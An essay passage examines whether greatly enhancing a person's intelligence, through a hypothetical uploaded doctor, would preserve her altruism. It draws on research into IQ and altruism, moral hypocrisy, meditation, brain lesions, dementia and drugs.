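Suppose the correlation between intelligence and altruism is 0.1, which is in the middle of the range researchers have found. We should then expect people who are five standard deviations above average in intelligence to be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 standard deviations above average in altruism. But they would differ from one another almost as much as other people do, because a correlation this weak leaves 99% of the variation unexplained. If altruism follows a bell curve, about 31% of them would be less altruistic than the average person today.

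The result depends heavily on which correlation we use:

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Expected altruism, in standard deviations | Share below today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | Hours volunteered, Erceg and colleagues | −0.30 | 62% |
| 0.04 | Self-rated altruism, Falk and colleagues | +0.20 | 42% |
| 0.10 | Chosen for illustration | +0.50 | 31% |
| 0.15 | Self-rated altruism, Elinder and Erixson | +0.75 | 22% |

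We already know that the doctor is unusually kind, so we can't treat her as a random member of this group. Say she starts two standard deviations above average in altruism. If the whole correlation of 0.1 is causal, five standard deviations of extra intelligence should take her to 2.5. If half of it comes from family background, she should reach 2.25, and if none of it is causal, she should stay at 2. The expected gain is so small that one moderately harmful side effect, such as losing the distress that kept her with dying patients, could cancel it.

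All of this assumes that the trend continues in a straight line far beyond the people anyone has tested. The top band of the Swedish test includes everyone with an IQ of about 126 or higher, which is less than two standard deviations above average, so we can't tell from the bands whether men at 150 gave more than men at 130. Only about one person in 3.5 million should reach an IQ of 175, five standard deviations above average, so a sample of 1.2 million probably wouldn't include anyone that high.

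Trends often change at the extremes. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* covers research in which income rose with intelligence across most of the population, but not among very high or very low earners. The trend for altruism might also flatten, reverse or steepen.

The IQ scale is also a problem. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, like a finishing position in a race. It doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, so doubling it has no clear meaning. At step one hundred the doctor can do things no human has ever done, and a ranking doesn't show how far ahead of everyone she is. Even if we knew the shape of the line, we couldn't place her on the horizontal axis.

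The kind of ability could matter too. In the Swedish data, logical and verbal scores predicted giving and voting better than spatial and technical scores did. Anglim (2022) combined many studies of intelligence and personality and found that openness to feelings and values correlated more strongly with accumulated knowledge than with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A laboratory that enhances whichever abilities are easiest to improve may miss the ones associated with kindness in ordinary people.

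### More capable but not wiser

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on ways to make people more intelligent and expects them to do good overall, partly by reducing the danger from advanced AI. But his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification) collects reasons they might do harm, including some he doesn't believe. One reason is that traits are hard to increase if they are hard to measure. We can measure IQ fairly easily, but nobody has a comparable test of wisdom, so enhancement could make people much more capable without making them much wiser.

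Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, not much would get broken. Strength alone would be disastrous, even though the child would be no worse a person than the day before. He also suggests that extremely intelligent people could become overconfident about when it is acceptable to break rules, and stop listening to advice. The doctor who forces a treatment on a whole city might be making this mistake.

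A reader's comment beneath the post argues that "strategic competence", the ability to recognise and act on what matters most, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Assuming their own IQ was 145, the reader estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent than they are, and observed that almost none of them are working to prevent a catastrophe from AI. The reader granted that these people might not have thought about it ten years ago, but considered that a weaker excuse now.

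The estimate of 11 million is probably too high, since it assumes that test scores worldwide match those of the rich countries where psychologists set the scale. The larger problem is that almost nobody works on these risks, whatever their intelligence, so finding few very able people working on them doesn't show that ability makes no difference. If one ordinary person in a million worked on them, and one very able person in 10,000, very able people would be a hundred times more likely to do so, yet 9,999 out of 10,000 of them would still be doing something else. Some very able people may also have considered the danger carefully and decided that it was small, or that others were better placed to help.

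Even so, the comment is a fair warning against expecting great intelligence alone to make someone altruistic. Most very able people evidently spend their lives on things other than altruism, as most of us do.

In a tentative reply, Benson-Tilsen puts strategic competence in the same category as wisdom, solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups, and cognitive empathy (working out what other people think and feel). He guesses that people who excel at these things combine high intelligence with other traits that nobody has yet identified. People with those traits would achieve far more if they had a higher IQ. Intelligence could also make up for a lack of those traits, but only inefficiently and with the help of good ideas from other people.

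If he is right, it makes sense to enhance people who have already shown good judgment, and the doctor is a better candidate than a brilliant stranger. But Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so he asks what would happen if it were open to everyone.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult mental work and that even values depend on understanding, so greater intelligence could improve all three. This is convincing about judgment. A doctor who can foresee that a new drug will bankrupt the clinics that supply it is more likely to avoid that harm than one who can't. The argument is less convincing about values, because understanding what people need doesn't make anyone want to provide it.

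His own example of intelligence making up for a missing trait shows the difference. He thinks a very intelligent person with no natural gift for cognitive empathy could still be good at it by working extremely hard. If an enhancement dulled the doctor's feeling for other people, she could likewise reason out what a frightened patient was going through. But she would have to make that effort for every patient, and she would do so only if she still wanted to know.

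## Does knowing oneself better strengthen or weaken altruism?

Around step fifty the doctor becomes able to watch her motives form, and some steps later she can adjust them. Self-awareness of this kind includes three separate abilities. Suppose she snaps at an administrator. She might notice that she is angry. She might also work out why, and realise that she minds being corrected in front of a student more than the budget cut she complained about. And she might be able to make herself less touchy in future. Having one ability doesn't guarantee the others. Plenty of people know exactly why they smoke but can't stop wanting to. Introspection can keep her values steady only if she has all three abilities and uses them to protect her concern for others.

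### A coin and a mirror

In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task earned tickets for a $30 raffle, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The stranger would never learn that anyone had chosen. *In a Very Different Voice* reported that 16 of 20 people took the better task, though afterwards only one called that the moral choice. The researchers suggested a coin toss to another 20 people. Ten of them tossed the coin, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. Honest tosses would turn out that favourably only about 1% of the time.

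Sie (2015) reports in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* that people who took the better task after tossing a coin rated the morality of their choice 7.1 out of 9, while those who took it without using the coin rated theirs 3.6. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, then examined how people managed to appear moral to themselves. To test whether people were misreading the coin in their own favour, the researchers labelled its sides to show who would get which task, but this made no difference. Next they put a mirror in the room. The people who tossed the coin now got the better task about as often as chance predicts, and the share of those who didn't toss it but took the better task fell to 62%. Batson's explanation is that people usually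 avoid comparing what they do with what they think is right, and that a mirror makes the comparison harder to avoid.

A third study again used a mirror, but nobody mentioned fairness beforehand. People who faced the mirror now acted less morally and changed their standards to fit their behavior. Sie reports that four of them said the most moral thing was to take the better task themselves, and five said no way of dividing the tasks was morally right. Only six thought they should use a random method or give the better task to the other person.

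So paying attention to themselves made people's conduct and standards match, but either one could change to fit the other. The doctor will face more and more decisions that no rule covers, such as how many copies of herself to run on electricity that a city's residents also want. If nobody has told her what would be fair, examining herself may only help her find a principle she is comfortable with.

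These experiments were small, with only ten or twenty people in many groups. Sie also doubts that the participants did anything wrong. Someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and spots an expensive bracelet has no duty to toss a coin for it with a helper who arrives a moment later. Similarly, a participant whom the experimenters put in charge of the tasks might reasonably think she was just lucky. On this reading, people accepted the fairness rule because the experimenters brought it up, and the mirror made them stick to it. Even so, self-awareness made them act on whatever standard they had in mind.

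### Meditation

Meditation trains attention. Many people expect it to make meditators kinder, but some traditional Buddhist teachers warn that mindfulness without ethics can go wrong. They give the example of a sniper who is fully aware of his body, feelings and intentions as he pulls the trigger.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and combined the results of 16. The overall correlation between meditating and being more prosocial was 0.26, so the average meditator scored higher than roughly 70% of the people who didn't meditate. Compassion and empathy rose, but meditation had no clear effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection with others.

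The reviewers rated none of the trials strong, and when a person taught the meditation, it was nearly always one of the study's authors. Kreplin and colleagues say that compassion increased only when the control group sat on a waiting list, not when it did another activity. Their figures don't really support this contrast. The estimated effect on compassion was 0.37 in trials with active control groups and 0.36 in trials with waiting lists. The first estimate was just less certain, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.78.

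I would worry more about what the trials measured.

 Some of them counted scores on a self-compassion questionnaire, and a person can become much kinder to herself without doing anything for anyone else.

Another review, which Christina Luberto and colleagues described at the *World Congress Integrative Medicine & Health 2017* (2017), had slightly more hopeful results. They searched the literature up to April 2016 and found 26 studies. *Creating mindful heroes* summarises their result as a small to medium effect on prosocial outcomes. The two teams searched only about a year apart, so they probably relied on many of the same trials, and their agreement adds little evidence.

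The kind of meditation may matter more than the amount. In mindfulness meditation people observe their thoughts and feelings, whereas in compassion meditation they call up warm feelings towards friends and strangers. *Spreading positive change* cites a study by Böckler and colleagues in which training of up to nine months made people behave more altruistically, and it attributes the change to the compassion-based practice. *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development* reports that compassion training has made adults more generous in economic games, while large trials of mindfulness in schools have had mixed results. People who practise compassion are trying to change their motives as well as observe them. If the gains come mostly from trying to change, they are evidence that people who want to become kinder can do so, but we can learn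 little from them about whether observing oneself makes anyone kinder.

Watching oneself can even make some people less helpful. In *Minding Your Own Business?*, Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2021) gave 366 adults either a short mindfulness exercise or a control exercise. Mindfulness reduced helping among people who tended to see themselves as independent, and increased it among those who saw themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. In a second study, the researchers first encouraged 325 people to think of themselves in one of these two ways. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When “Om” Sounds Like “I’m”*, mindfulness then made people 33% less likely to volunteer if they had been thinking of themselves as independent, and 40% more likely if they had been thinking of their ties to others.

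The exercises were brief, so years of practice might have different effects. But the finding suggests attention strengthens whatever view people already have of themselves. At step zero the doctor belongs to a ward, a town and a circle of friends. By step one hundred she needs none of them and may be living a thousand times faster than they do. She could easily come to think of herself as separate from everyone. The same attention could then help her patients at step fifty and harm them later.

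### Can people tell why they act?

People are often wrong about their motives, so attending to them may not help much. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them.

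People can be just as wrong about their moral views. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published an experiment in which 160 people filled in a survey on moral questions. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it convincingly.

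Most people also overrate their own generosity. Sie cites a study in which Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity drive. Eighty-three percent said they would, and the students guessed that 56% of their peers would. In the end, 43% did. The students predicted other people's behavior much more accurately than their own, which is one reason to ask the doctor's friends, as well as the doctor, what she is likely to do. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) found a related bias. In two of their experiments, people expected their public good deeds to seem more principled to others than the same deeds seemed to people judging someone else.

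More accurate self-knowledge would reduce moral hypocrisy only if hypocrites are deceiving themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies with 256 people that suggest they aren't. Participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide who got the money only if they could fudge the result. Someone who insists on being able to cheat seems to know what she is doing. If that is typical, a hypocrite who became perfectly self-aware would learn nothing new about her motives and so have no new reason to change.

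### Reminders of past honesty

Çıbık and Sgroi (2021), in *The Effect of Self-Awareness and Competition on Dishonesty*, tested whether thinking about their own conduct affects how honestly people behave. They asked online workers to write about a time in the past year when they had been honest or dishonest, while a control group wrote nothing. Everyone then worked on number puzzles and reported their own score, which determined their pay. Those who wrote about their conduct claimed to have solved about 5.0 puzzles on average, compared with about 5.8 in the control group, so they probably cheated less.

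The same people also played a game in which they could earn more by giving a stranger false advice. With little money at stake, 53% of the writers lied, compared with 39% of the control group. With more at stake, the figures were 59% and 50%. Whether people had written about being honest or dishonest made little difference.

Çıbık and Sgroi conclude that self-awareness makes people more honest when they work alone and less honest when they compete. Their results contradict the claim about competition. In a later version of the puzzle, only people who scored in the top half got a bonus, and the group asked to write still claimed lower scores than the control group, about 5.4 against more than 7. The researchers had also removed everyone who wrote something irrelevant, which in this second round was more than half of the people asked to write. The control group had nothing to write, so its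 careless members stayed in. This difference might explain why the writing group reported lower puzzle scores, but it is harder to see how it would make them lie more in the advice game.

Another of their suggestions fits the doctor's case better. Lying in the advice game is easier to excuse because the rules offer it as one of two options and the stranger decides whether to believe the message. The doctor will often be in that position, since governments will ask for her advice and then make the formal decision themselves.

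### When excuses are cheap

To explain their results, Çıbık and Sgroi adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin. It works for selfishness in general as well as for lying. A person chooses how selfishly to act, *X*, and how much selfishness to excuse, *Y*. She gains *U*(*X*) from acting selfishly, suffers discomfort *D*(*X* − *Y*) over whatever goes beyond her excuses, and pays a cost *C*(*Y*) for believing those excuses. She picks the *X* and *Y* that give her the most overall:

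*U*(*X*) − *D*(*X* − *Y*) − *C*(*Y*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *U* = 6*X*, *D* = *d*(*X* − *Y*)²/2 and *C* = *cY*²/2. A larger *d* means she minds falling short of her standards more, and a larger *c* means she finds excuses harder to believe. Her best choices are then *Y* = 6/*c* and *X* = 6/*c* + 6/*d*. Paying attention to herself should raise *d*, and knowing her motives accurately should raise *c*. But being able to edit her own beliefs about right and wrong could lower *c*, because she could make herself believe almost any excuse.

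| The doctor's abilities | *d* | *c* | Selfishness she excuses (*Y*) | Total selfishness (*X*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Pays close attention | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pays attention and sees through excuses | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Pays attention and can edit her standards | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Attention alone can't make her less selfish than her excuses allow, however large *d* becomes. In the last row she ends up more selfish than she began, and feels less guilty about most of her selfishness. The numbers are made up. Greater accuracy could make excuses harder to believe while self-editing makes them easier to believe, and nobody knows which would happen faster.

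The model also assumes that she is tempted to act selfishly. If she gained nothing from it, the 6 would be 0 and she would have nothing to excuse. Self-awareness matters most for someone with mixed motives, which the doctor probably has.

### Learning where kindness came from

A doctor who understood her motives completely would also know their history. Evolution can favour helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes, which biologists call kin selection. In the simplest version, a gene for helping a full sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, since full siblings share half their genes by descent. Helping someone unrelated can also benefit the helper if that person returns the favour or if onlookers think better of the helper. The doctor might discover that her tenderness towards frightened patients comes from instincts that evolved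 for looking after children, and that she started paying for bed nets the same year as a colleague she admired.

The discovery about instincts concerns only her ancestors. As Yudkowsky told den Otter, it doesn't show that she values her patients for the sake of her genes. The discovery about her colleague is more worrying, because she may still be donating to be admired. She could check by asking herself whether she would still want the children to have nets if nobody knew she had paid.

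Someone who examined her own motives might well find that she cares about others for their own sake. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson argues that feeling empathic concern can lead people to care about others' welfare and not only their own. In a 1981 experiment by Batson's team, students watched a young woman called Elaine, who was acting, appear to receive painful electric shocks. They could take her place, or leave after watching only the first two of ten rounds. Two of the 11 students who believed that Elaine was unlike them offered to take her place, compared with ten of the 11 who believed that she was very like them and so presumably felt more for her. Students who only wanted to stop feeling upset could have left. The groups were tiny, and critics have suggested other selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt, which Batson's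 later experiments tried to rule out.

Good experiments on how people react to learning the evolutionary origins of their kindness are hard to find. One famous case is George Price, who worked on the mathematics of how altruism evolves. In the early 1970s he gave away nearly everything he owned to homeless people in London, and in 1975 he killed himself. Some people have interpreted his giving as an attempt to prove that altruism could be more than his equations implied. But Price had also gone through a religious conversion and was ill, so we can't tell how much his theory influenced his actions.

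The doctor could dismiss her kindness as a mere product of evolution, although, as Yudkowsky also pointed out, selfishness evolved too. She could decide to keep it because it is hers now, whatever produced it. Or she could extend it to people far away, if she decided that having evolved to favour people nearby was no reason to keep favouring them.

She can't decide which to choose from the history alone. To extend her kindness, she must already care about the people it reaches and want to treat similar cases the same way. Even then, she could become consistent by caring less about the patients nearby, much as people facing a mirror in Batson's experiment changed their standards to fit their conduct. Self-knowledge does rule out some mistakes. If she believed she gave purely out of love and finds that she mostly wanted praise, she can't honestly go on believing it. But she could respond by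 trying to become more loving or by looking for an easier way to get praise.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought understanding our feelings was unlikely to destroy them. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) contrasts ordinary attitudes such as gratitude and resentment with an "objective attitude", which means seeing a person as something to manage, treat or cure. A psychiatrist may take this attitude towards a patient, and any of us may take it for a while to relieve the strain of involvement. Strawson didn't think we could live that way all the time, even if we became convinced that everything people do has causes outside their control. He thought it useless to ask whether it would be rational to do something our nature doesn't allow.

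This is reassuring about ordinary people, but the doctor can change her nature. Once she sees the causes of her own moods, she will probably see the causes of her patients' moods too, and she might find it efficient to treat people as mechanisms all day. Strawson briefly considers what would follow if we had such a "godlike choice", and says that the truth of determinism wouldn't settle it. The doctor would have to weigh what she and others would gain and lose, and her answer would depend on what she still cared about.

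### Wanting to be kind

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of what it is to make a desire one's own. Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their desires. A doctor might want both to go home and to stay with a dying patient. If she wants the second desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A creature with no such volitions, which he calls a "wanton", follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

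Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. The wanton addict may scheme cleverly to get the drug, but never considers whether he wants to crave it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to renew it. His craving has a physical cause that he can't control, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants that craving to move him.

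The doctor could be a willing addict of kindness. She didn't choose the instincts behind it, but she could want them to guide her and, once able to adjust her motives, strengthen them if they weakened. Self-awareness would help a great deal by letting her notice the weakening early. An ordinary person who feels her sympathy fading can only try to revive it by spending time with people who need her.

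But Frankfurt's account doesn't require people to want good desires. He says explicitly that they needn't judge their desires morally, and may judge them capriciously. He notes that some people who wish to be kind are kind without effort, and that nastiness can come just as easily to people who wish to be nasty. Suppose an ambitious surgeon goes through the same hundred steps as the doctor. At step fifty he sees that his hunger for status probably evolved because it helped his ancestors have more children. He decides that he likes being ambitious, and removes the guilt that sometimes slowed him down. He understands himself as well as the doctor does and endorses his motives just as firmly.

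Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that an enhanced person will evaluate her desires. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't a wanton, and allows that a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order". An enhanced person might also evaluate her desires too much, asking whether she wants to be kind, then whether she wants to want that, and so on. Unless she commits wholeheartedly to a desire, Frankfurt says, only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" will keep her from going on forever. An upload that never tires would have to rely on common sense or commitment.

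There is some reason to hope that many people given this power would use it to bring their desires into line with their ideals, and so become kinder. Many of us are more selfish than we would like to be, and hardly anyone in Batson's first experiment said it was moral to take the better task for themselves. But calling something moral requires no sacrifice, and may show only how people want to appear. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that healthy young people were much less willing to take drugs that would improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than drugs that would improve their memory. They may have felt that they were kind enough already, or feared becoming someone else.

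A lot depends on which motives the doctor wants to have when she first becomes able to adjust them. At least ten steps earlier, engineers reduced the distress that used to keep her awake after a bad night. She will be able to see exactly what that distress did for her patients and may be able to restore it, but whether she does will depend on how much she still minds losing it.

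## What happens to altruism when the brain itself is altered?

At step forty the engineers meant to reduce the doctor's distress and leave her intelligence alone. Nobody has tried that on an upload, but injuries, diseases, drugs and electrodes have altered many people's brains, and researchers have recorded how well some of them could still think and how they treated others. Either caring or reasoning can decline a long way while the other holds up fairly well, so the doctor's friends can't rely on her test scores to judge her kindness.

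### Which parts of the brain do the caring?

Staying with a frightened patient takes several abilities. The doctor has to notice the patient's fear, and may feel a little of it herself. She has to want him to feel better, and want that more than going home. If she leaves anyway, she may feel guilty and come in early the next day.

These abilities depend on different but overlapping parts of the brain. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps people recognise fear in a face. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex become active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), behind the lower middle of the forehead, helps people weigh how much an outcome matters to them, including outcomes for other people. Damage there can also weaken guilt and pity. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle relies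 more on the outer sides of the frontal and parietal lobes. The abilities also rely on each other, since the doctor needs her vmPFC to decide which puzzles are worth her time and her reasoning to work out what a patient needs.

The most famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his head. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account, in which he kept his speech, memory and intelligence but no longer seemed to care about other people's feelings or his commitments to them. According to *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*, the bar damaged his vmPFC on both sides. But the records of his behavior are thin, and he later spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job unsuited to a wholly unreliable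 man. A modern patient known as EVR, a married father and community leader, also changed profoundly after surgeons removed a large tumour from his vmPFC.

### Squeezing a handle for a stranger

Doctors tend to write up their most striking patients, so comparisons between groups are better evidence than case reports. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 with none. The three groups had similar cognitive ability. On each turn, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn two to ten credits. They were earning money for themselves on half the turns and for an anonymous stranger on the other half.

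The patients with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but roughly a quarter less for the stranger. Even after choosing to squeeze for the stranger, they reached the required force only 87% of the time, compared with 95% when the money was for themselves. Healthy people reached it about 97% of the time in both cases. The patients were evidently strong enough, but sometimes agreed to help and then didn't try very hard. If the doctor lost concern in this way, she might still say yes to every request but put less effort into helping.

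The exact location of the damage mattered. Patients with injuries near the midline of the brain were less willing to help, while those with injuries a centimetre or two to the side were more willing than other vmPFC patients. So a small error in an emulation or an upgrade could plausibly make the doctor either more or less altruistic.

Scheffer and colleagues expected 13 patients with vmPFC damage to avoid empathy more than other people, but found no evidence that they did. Participants saw pictures of refugee children and chose each time whether to focus on the child's feelings or appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, people with other brain injuries 44%, and healthy people 37%. In another task, all three groups chose to imagine someone else's reaction rather than report their own about a third of the time. A study this small could miss a moderate difference, but the patients'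 averages showed no sign of one in the expected direction.

The two studies' results may differ because Scheffer's participants only had to think about other people, while Lockwood's had to do something tiring for them. The doctor could likewise still be willing to talk about suffering, and talk about it well, after becoming less willing to give up an evening to relieve it. One of the results could also be a fluke. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) supports Lockwood's finding, but much of the team is the same. Some earlier work even linked vmPFC damage to greater willingness to cooperate with a group.

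### When dementia starts with conduct

Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, and often changes people's conduct while their memory is still fairly good. Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. In 2015 Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues searched the medical records of patients at a San Francisco clinic for crimes that began during the illness. They found such crimes in the records of 64 of 171 patients with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (37%) and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's (8%).

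This suggests that people can lose much of their memory and reasoning and still behave decently, and can also behave much worse while those abilities are relatively intact. But people with frontotemporal dementia are often younger and more active, so they have more chances to offend. Many of the offences were also minor, such as shoplifting, and someone who steals because she can no longer resist an impulse may still love her children as much as before.

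The disease also changes what patients judge to be right. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients were unusually willing to accept direct harm to someone for a better overall result, even in cases where most people easily agree that it would be wrong. Patients who were worse at processing emotion in faces accepted such harm more often.

A person can accept killing one patient to save five because she cares a great deal about the five, or because the killing hardly bothers her. An upload whose distress engineers had reduced might start to accept it too, and her friends could take this for the impartiality that Sidgwick admired. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues found that ordinary people who readily accepted such sacrifices showed no greater concern for humanity as a whole and tended to be more lenient about selfish behavior.

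### People who turned to crime after a brain injury

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 published cases of previously normal people who committed crimes after brain damage. No single region was injured in every case. The researchers used scans of healthy people to find areas whose activity normally rises and falls with that of each injured spot. All 17 spots belonged to one network, which included regions involved in moral judgment, weighing options and understanding other minds, but not those involved in empathy or cognitive control. Another 23 cases, where it was less clear that the injury came before the crimes, gave much the same result. Vanderbilt Health's *Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making* reports that 16 of the original 17 spots had links to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

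If this is right, engineers could damage a person's conduct through an error almost anywhere in a large network, without touching the vmPFC. But the method is now in dispute. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* describes how Martijn van den Heuvel's team in Amsterdam applied the method to randomly placed imaginary injuries and got essentially the same map that other researchers had reported for psychosis, migraine and addiction. Van den Heuvel thinks this happens because every study draws on the same scans of healthy brains, so the combined map mostly reproduces basic features of those scans.

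Supporters of the method reply that good studies test whether a map is specific to one condition. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, quotes František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both camps, who thinks the truth lies somewhere in between. Darby and colleagues compared their cases with injuries that cause four other conditions and found a different pattern. This is some evidence that their map is specific, though four conditions are not many to compare against.

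Later studies haven't settled the matter. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, used the same method on 61 injuries that led to aggression and found two networks, one related to motivation and the other to loss of restraint. But 29 of their patients also appeared in the earlier work on crime, so their study is not an independent test. Filley (2026), in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, describes a comparison of 17 offenders with more than 700 other patients. The comparison implicated the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres connecting the amygdala with the underside of the frontal lobe. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* concludes that Gage's injury also disconnected an uncinate fasciculus.

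Filley points out that most people with damage to this bundle never commit a violent crime. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, the neuropsychologist Huw Williams says that brain injury roughly doubles the risk of offending. He also notes that a collection of published cases leaves out everyone who had the same injury and did not offend. A doctor who had stopped caring about strangers might also never break a law, especially if governments had begun to let her write the laws.

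### Kidney donors, pills and a nasal spray

Researchers study altruism in unusually generous people as well as in people with brain damage. Abigail Marsh, for example, studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. In 2014 her team reported that 19 such donors had a larger right amygdala than 20 other people, and that it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier research had found the reverse pattern in people with psychopathic traits. In a later experiment, Marsh's group asked donors to choose between keeping money and sharing it with people at varying social distances. Most people share much less with strangers than with friends, but the donors' generosity declined far less with social distance.

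Kidney donors are therefore a rare example of the wide concern the doctor's patients hope for. But the brain-scan samples were small, and nobody scanned the donors as children, so a lifetime of attending to other people might have changed their amygdalas. Scheffer's team also found no sign that people with amygdala damage were less willing to empathise. Enlarging the doctor's amygdala would be a very speculative way to make her kinder.

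Drug experiments can show cause and effect, since researchers decide who takes what. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. Compared with a placebo, it made them more likely to condemn killing one person to save several, at least where the killing was vivid and personal. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game where rejecting an offer costs the other player money. The effects were stronger in volunteers who were already more empathetic.

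Crockett's group followed this up in 2015 with real electric shocks. People on a placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger. People on citalopram gave up roughly 60p and 73p. The drug raised both amounts by about the same proportion, so it seems to have made people mind pain more in general, without making them less selfish. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, removed the extra concern that people on a placebo showed for the stranger.

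These effects came from single doses in a laboratory and may not last. Other drug findings have not held up. In 2005 a well-known experiment suggested that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money. Trust isn't altruism, but oxytocin became many people's favourite candidate for a drug that increases kindness. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the test on 677 people in 2020, they found no overall effect.

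### What an implant leaves to the old brain

An implant that enlarges memory or speeds up calculation could leave the doctor's vmPFC, amygdala and hormones as they were. Her old motives would then have to direct much greater abilities. This may be the safest route, but greater ability can also make a loss of concern harder to notice.

Lockwood's team described people's choices with a formula for the value *V* of helping:

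*V* = *R* − *KE*²

*R* is the reward to the other person, *E* is the effort, and *K* measures how much effort puts the helper off. When the reward went to a stranger, *K* was about 2.2 times as high in people with vmPFC damage as in people with other brain injuries. When participants were earning for themselves, *K* was almost identical in the two groups.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that helping a patient is worth 6, takes an effort of 4, and the doctor's *K* is 0.2. The value of helping is 6 − 0.2 × 4² = 2.8, so she helps. If an injury raises her *K* to 0.44, the value drops to about −1 and she doesn't help. If she then gets an implant that halves the effort, the value rises to 6 − 0.44 × 2², or about 4.2, and she helps more readily than she did before the injury. Her patients would discover the damage only when helping them required something that the implant hadn't made easier.

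Implants and drugs can also change motives directly. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, which treat stiffness and tremor by imitating dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. Patients taking these drugs can think clearly and still want things they didn't want before.

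Deep brain stimulation treats the same disease with implanted electrodes. In a Dutch case from 2004, stimulation restored a man's ability to move but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the current off, he was lucid but could barely leave his bed. In that state, he chose to have the stimulation on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

Philosophers have written a great deal about such personality changes, but Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that they had gone far beyond the evidence and kept discussing the same few cases. The disease, changes in medication and marital strain can all alter how a patient behaves after surgery. Some patients say they no longer feel like themselves. That deserves to be taken seriously, but it doesn't tell us whether they care less about other people, since mania can make someone reckless and very generous in the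 same week.

### An upload with something missing

The citalopram and levodopa experiments suggest that modest changes in serotonin and dopamine affect how much harm people will do for money. Most brain models still leave out these neuromodulators, and a designer might put off adding them because a model can do a good deal of useful processing without them. But the wrong serotonin settings could permanently change an upload's willingness to harm others, in ways nobody had tested.

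The laboratory's first checks would probably make matters worse. Memory and puzzle-solving are easy to score, so engineers would tend to fix whatever lowered those scores. But people with vmPFC damage can do well on such tests, so an emulation could pass them even if the part that matters most to her patients were badly wrong. The engineers would need very different tests to detect the error.

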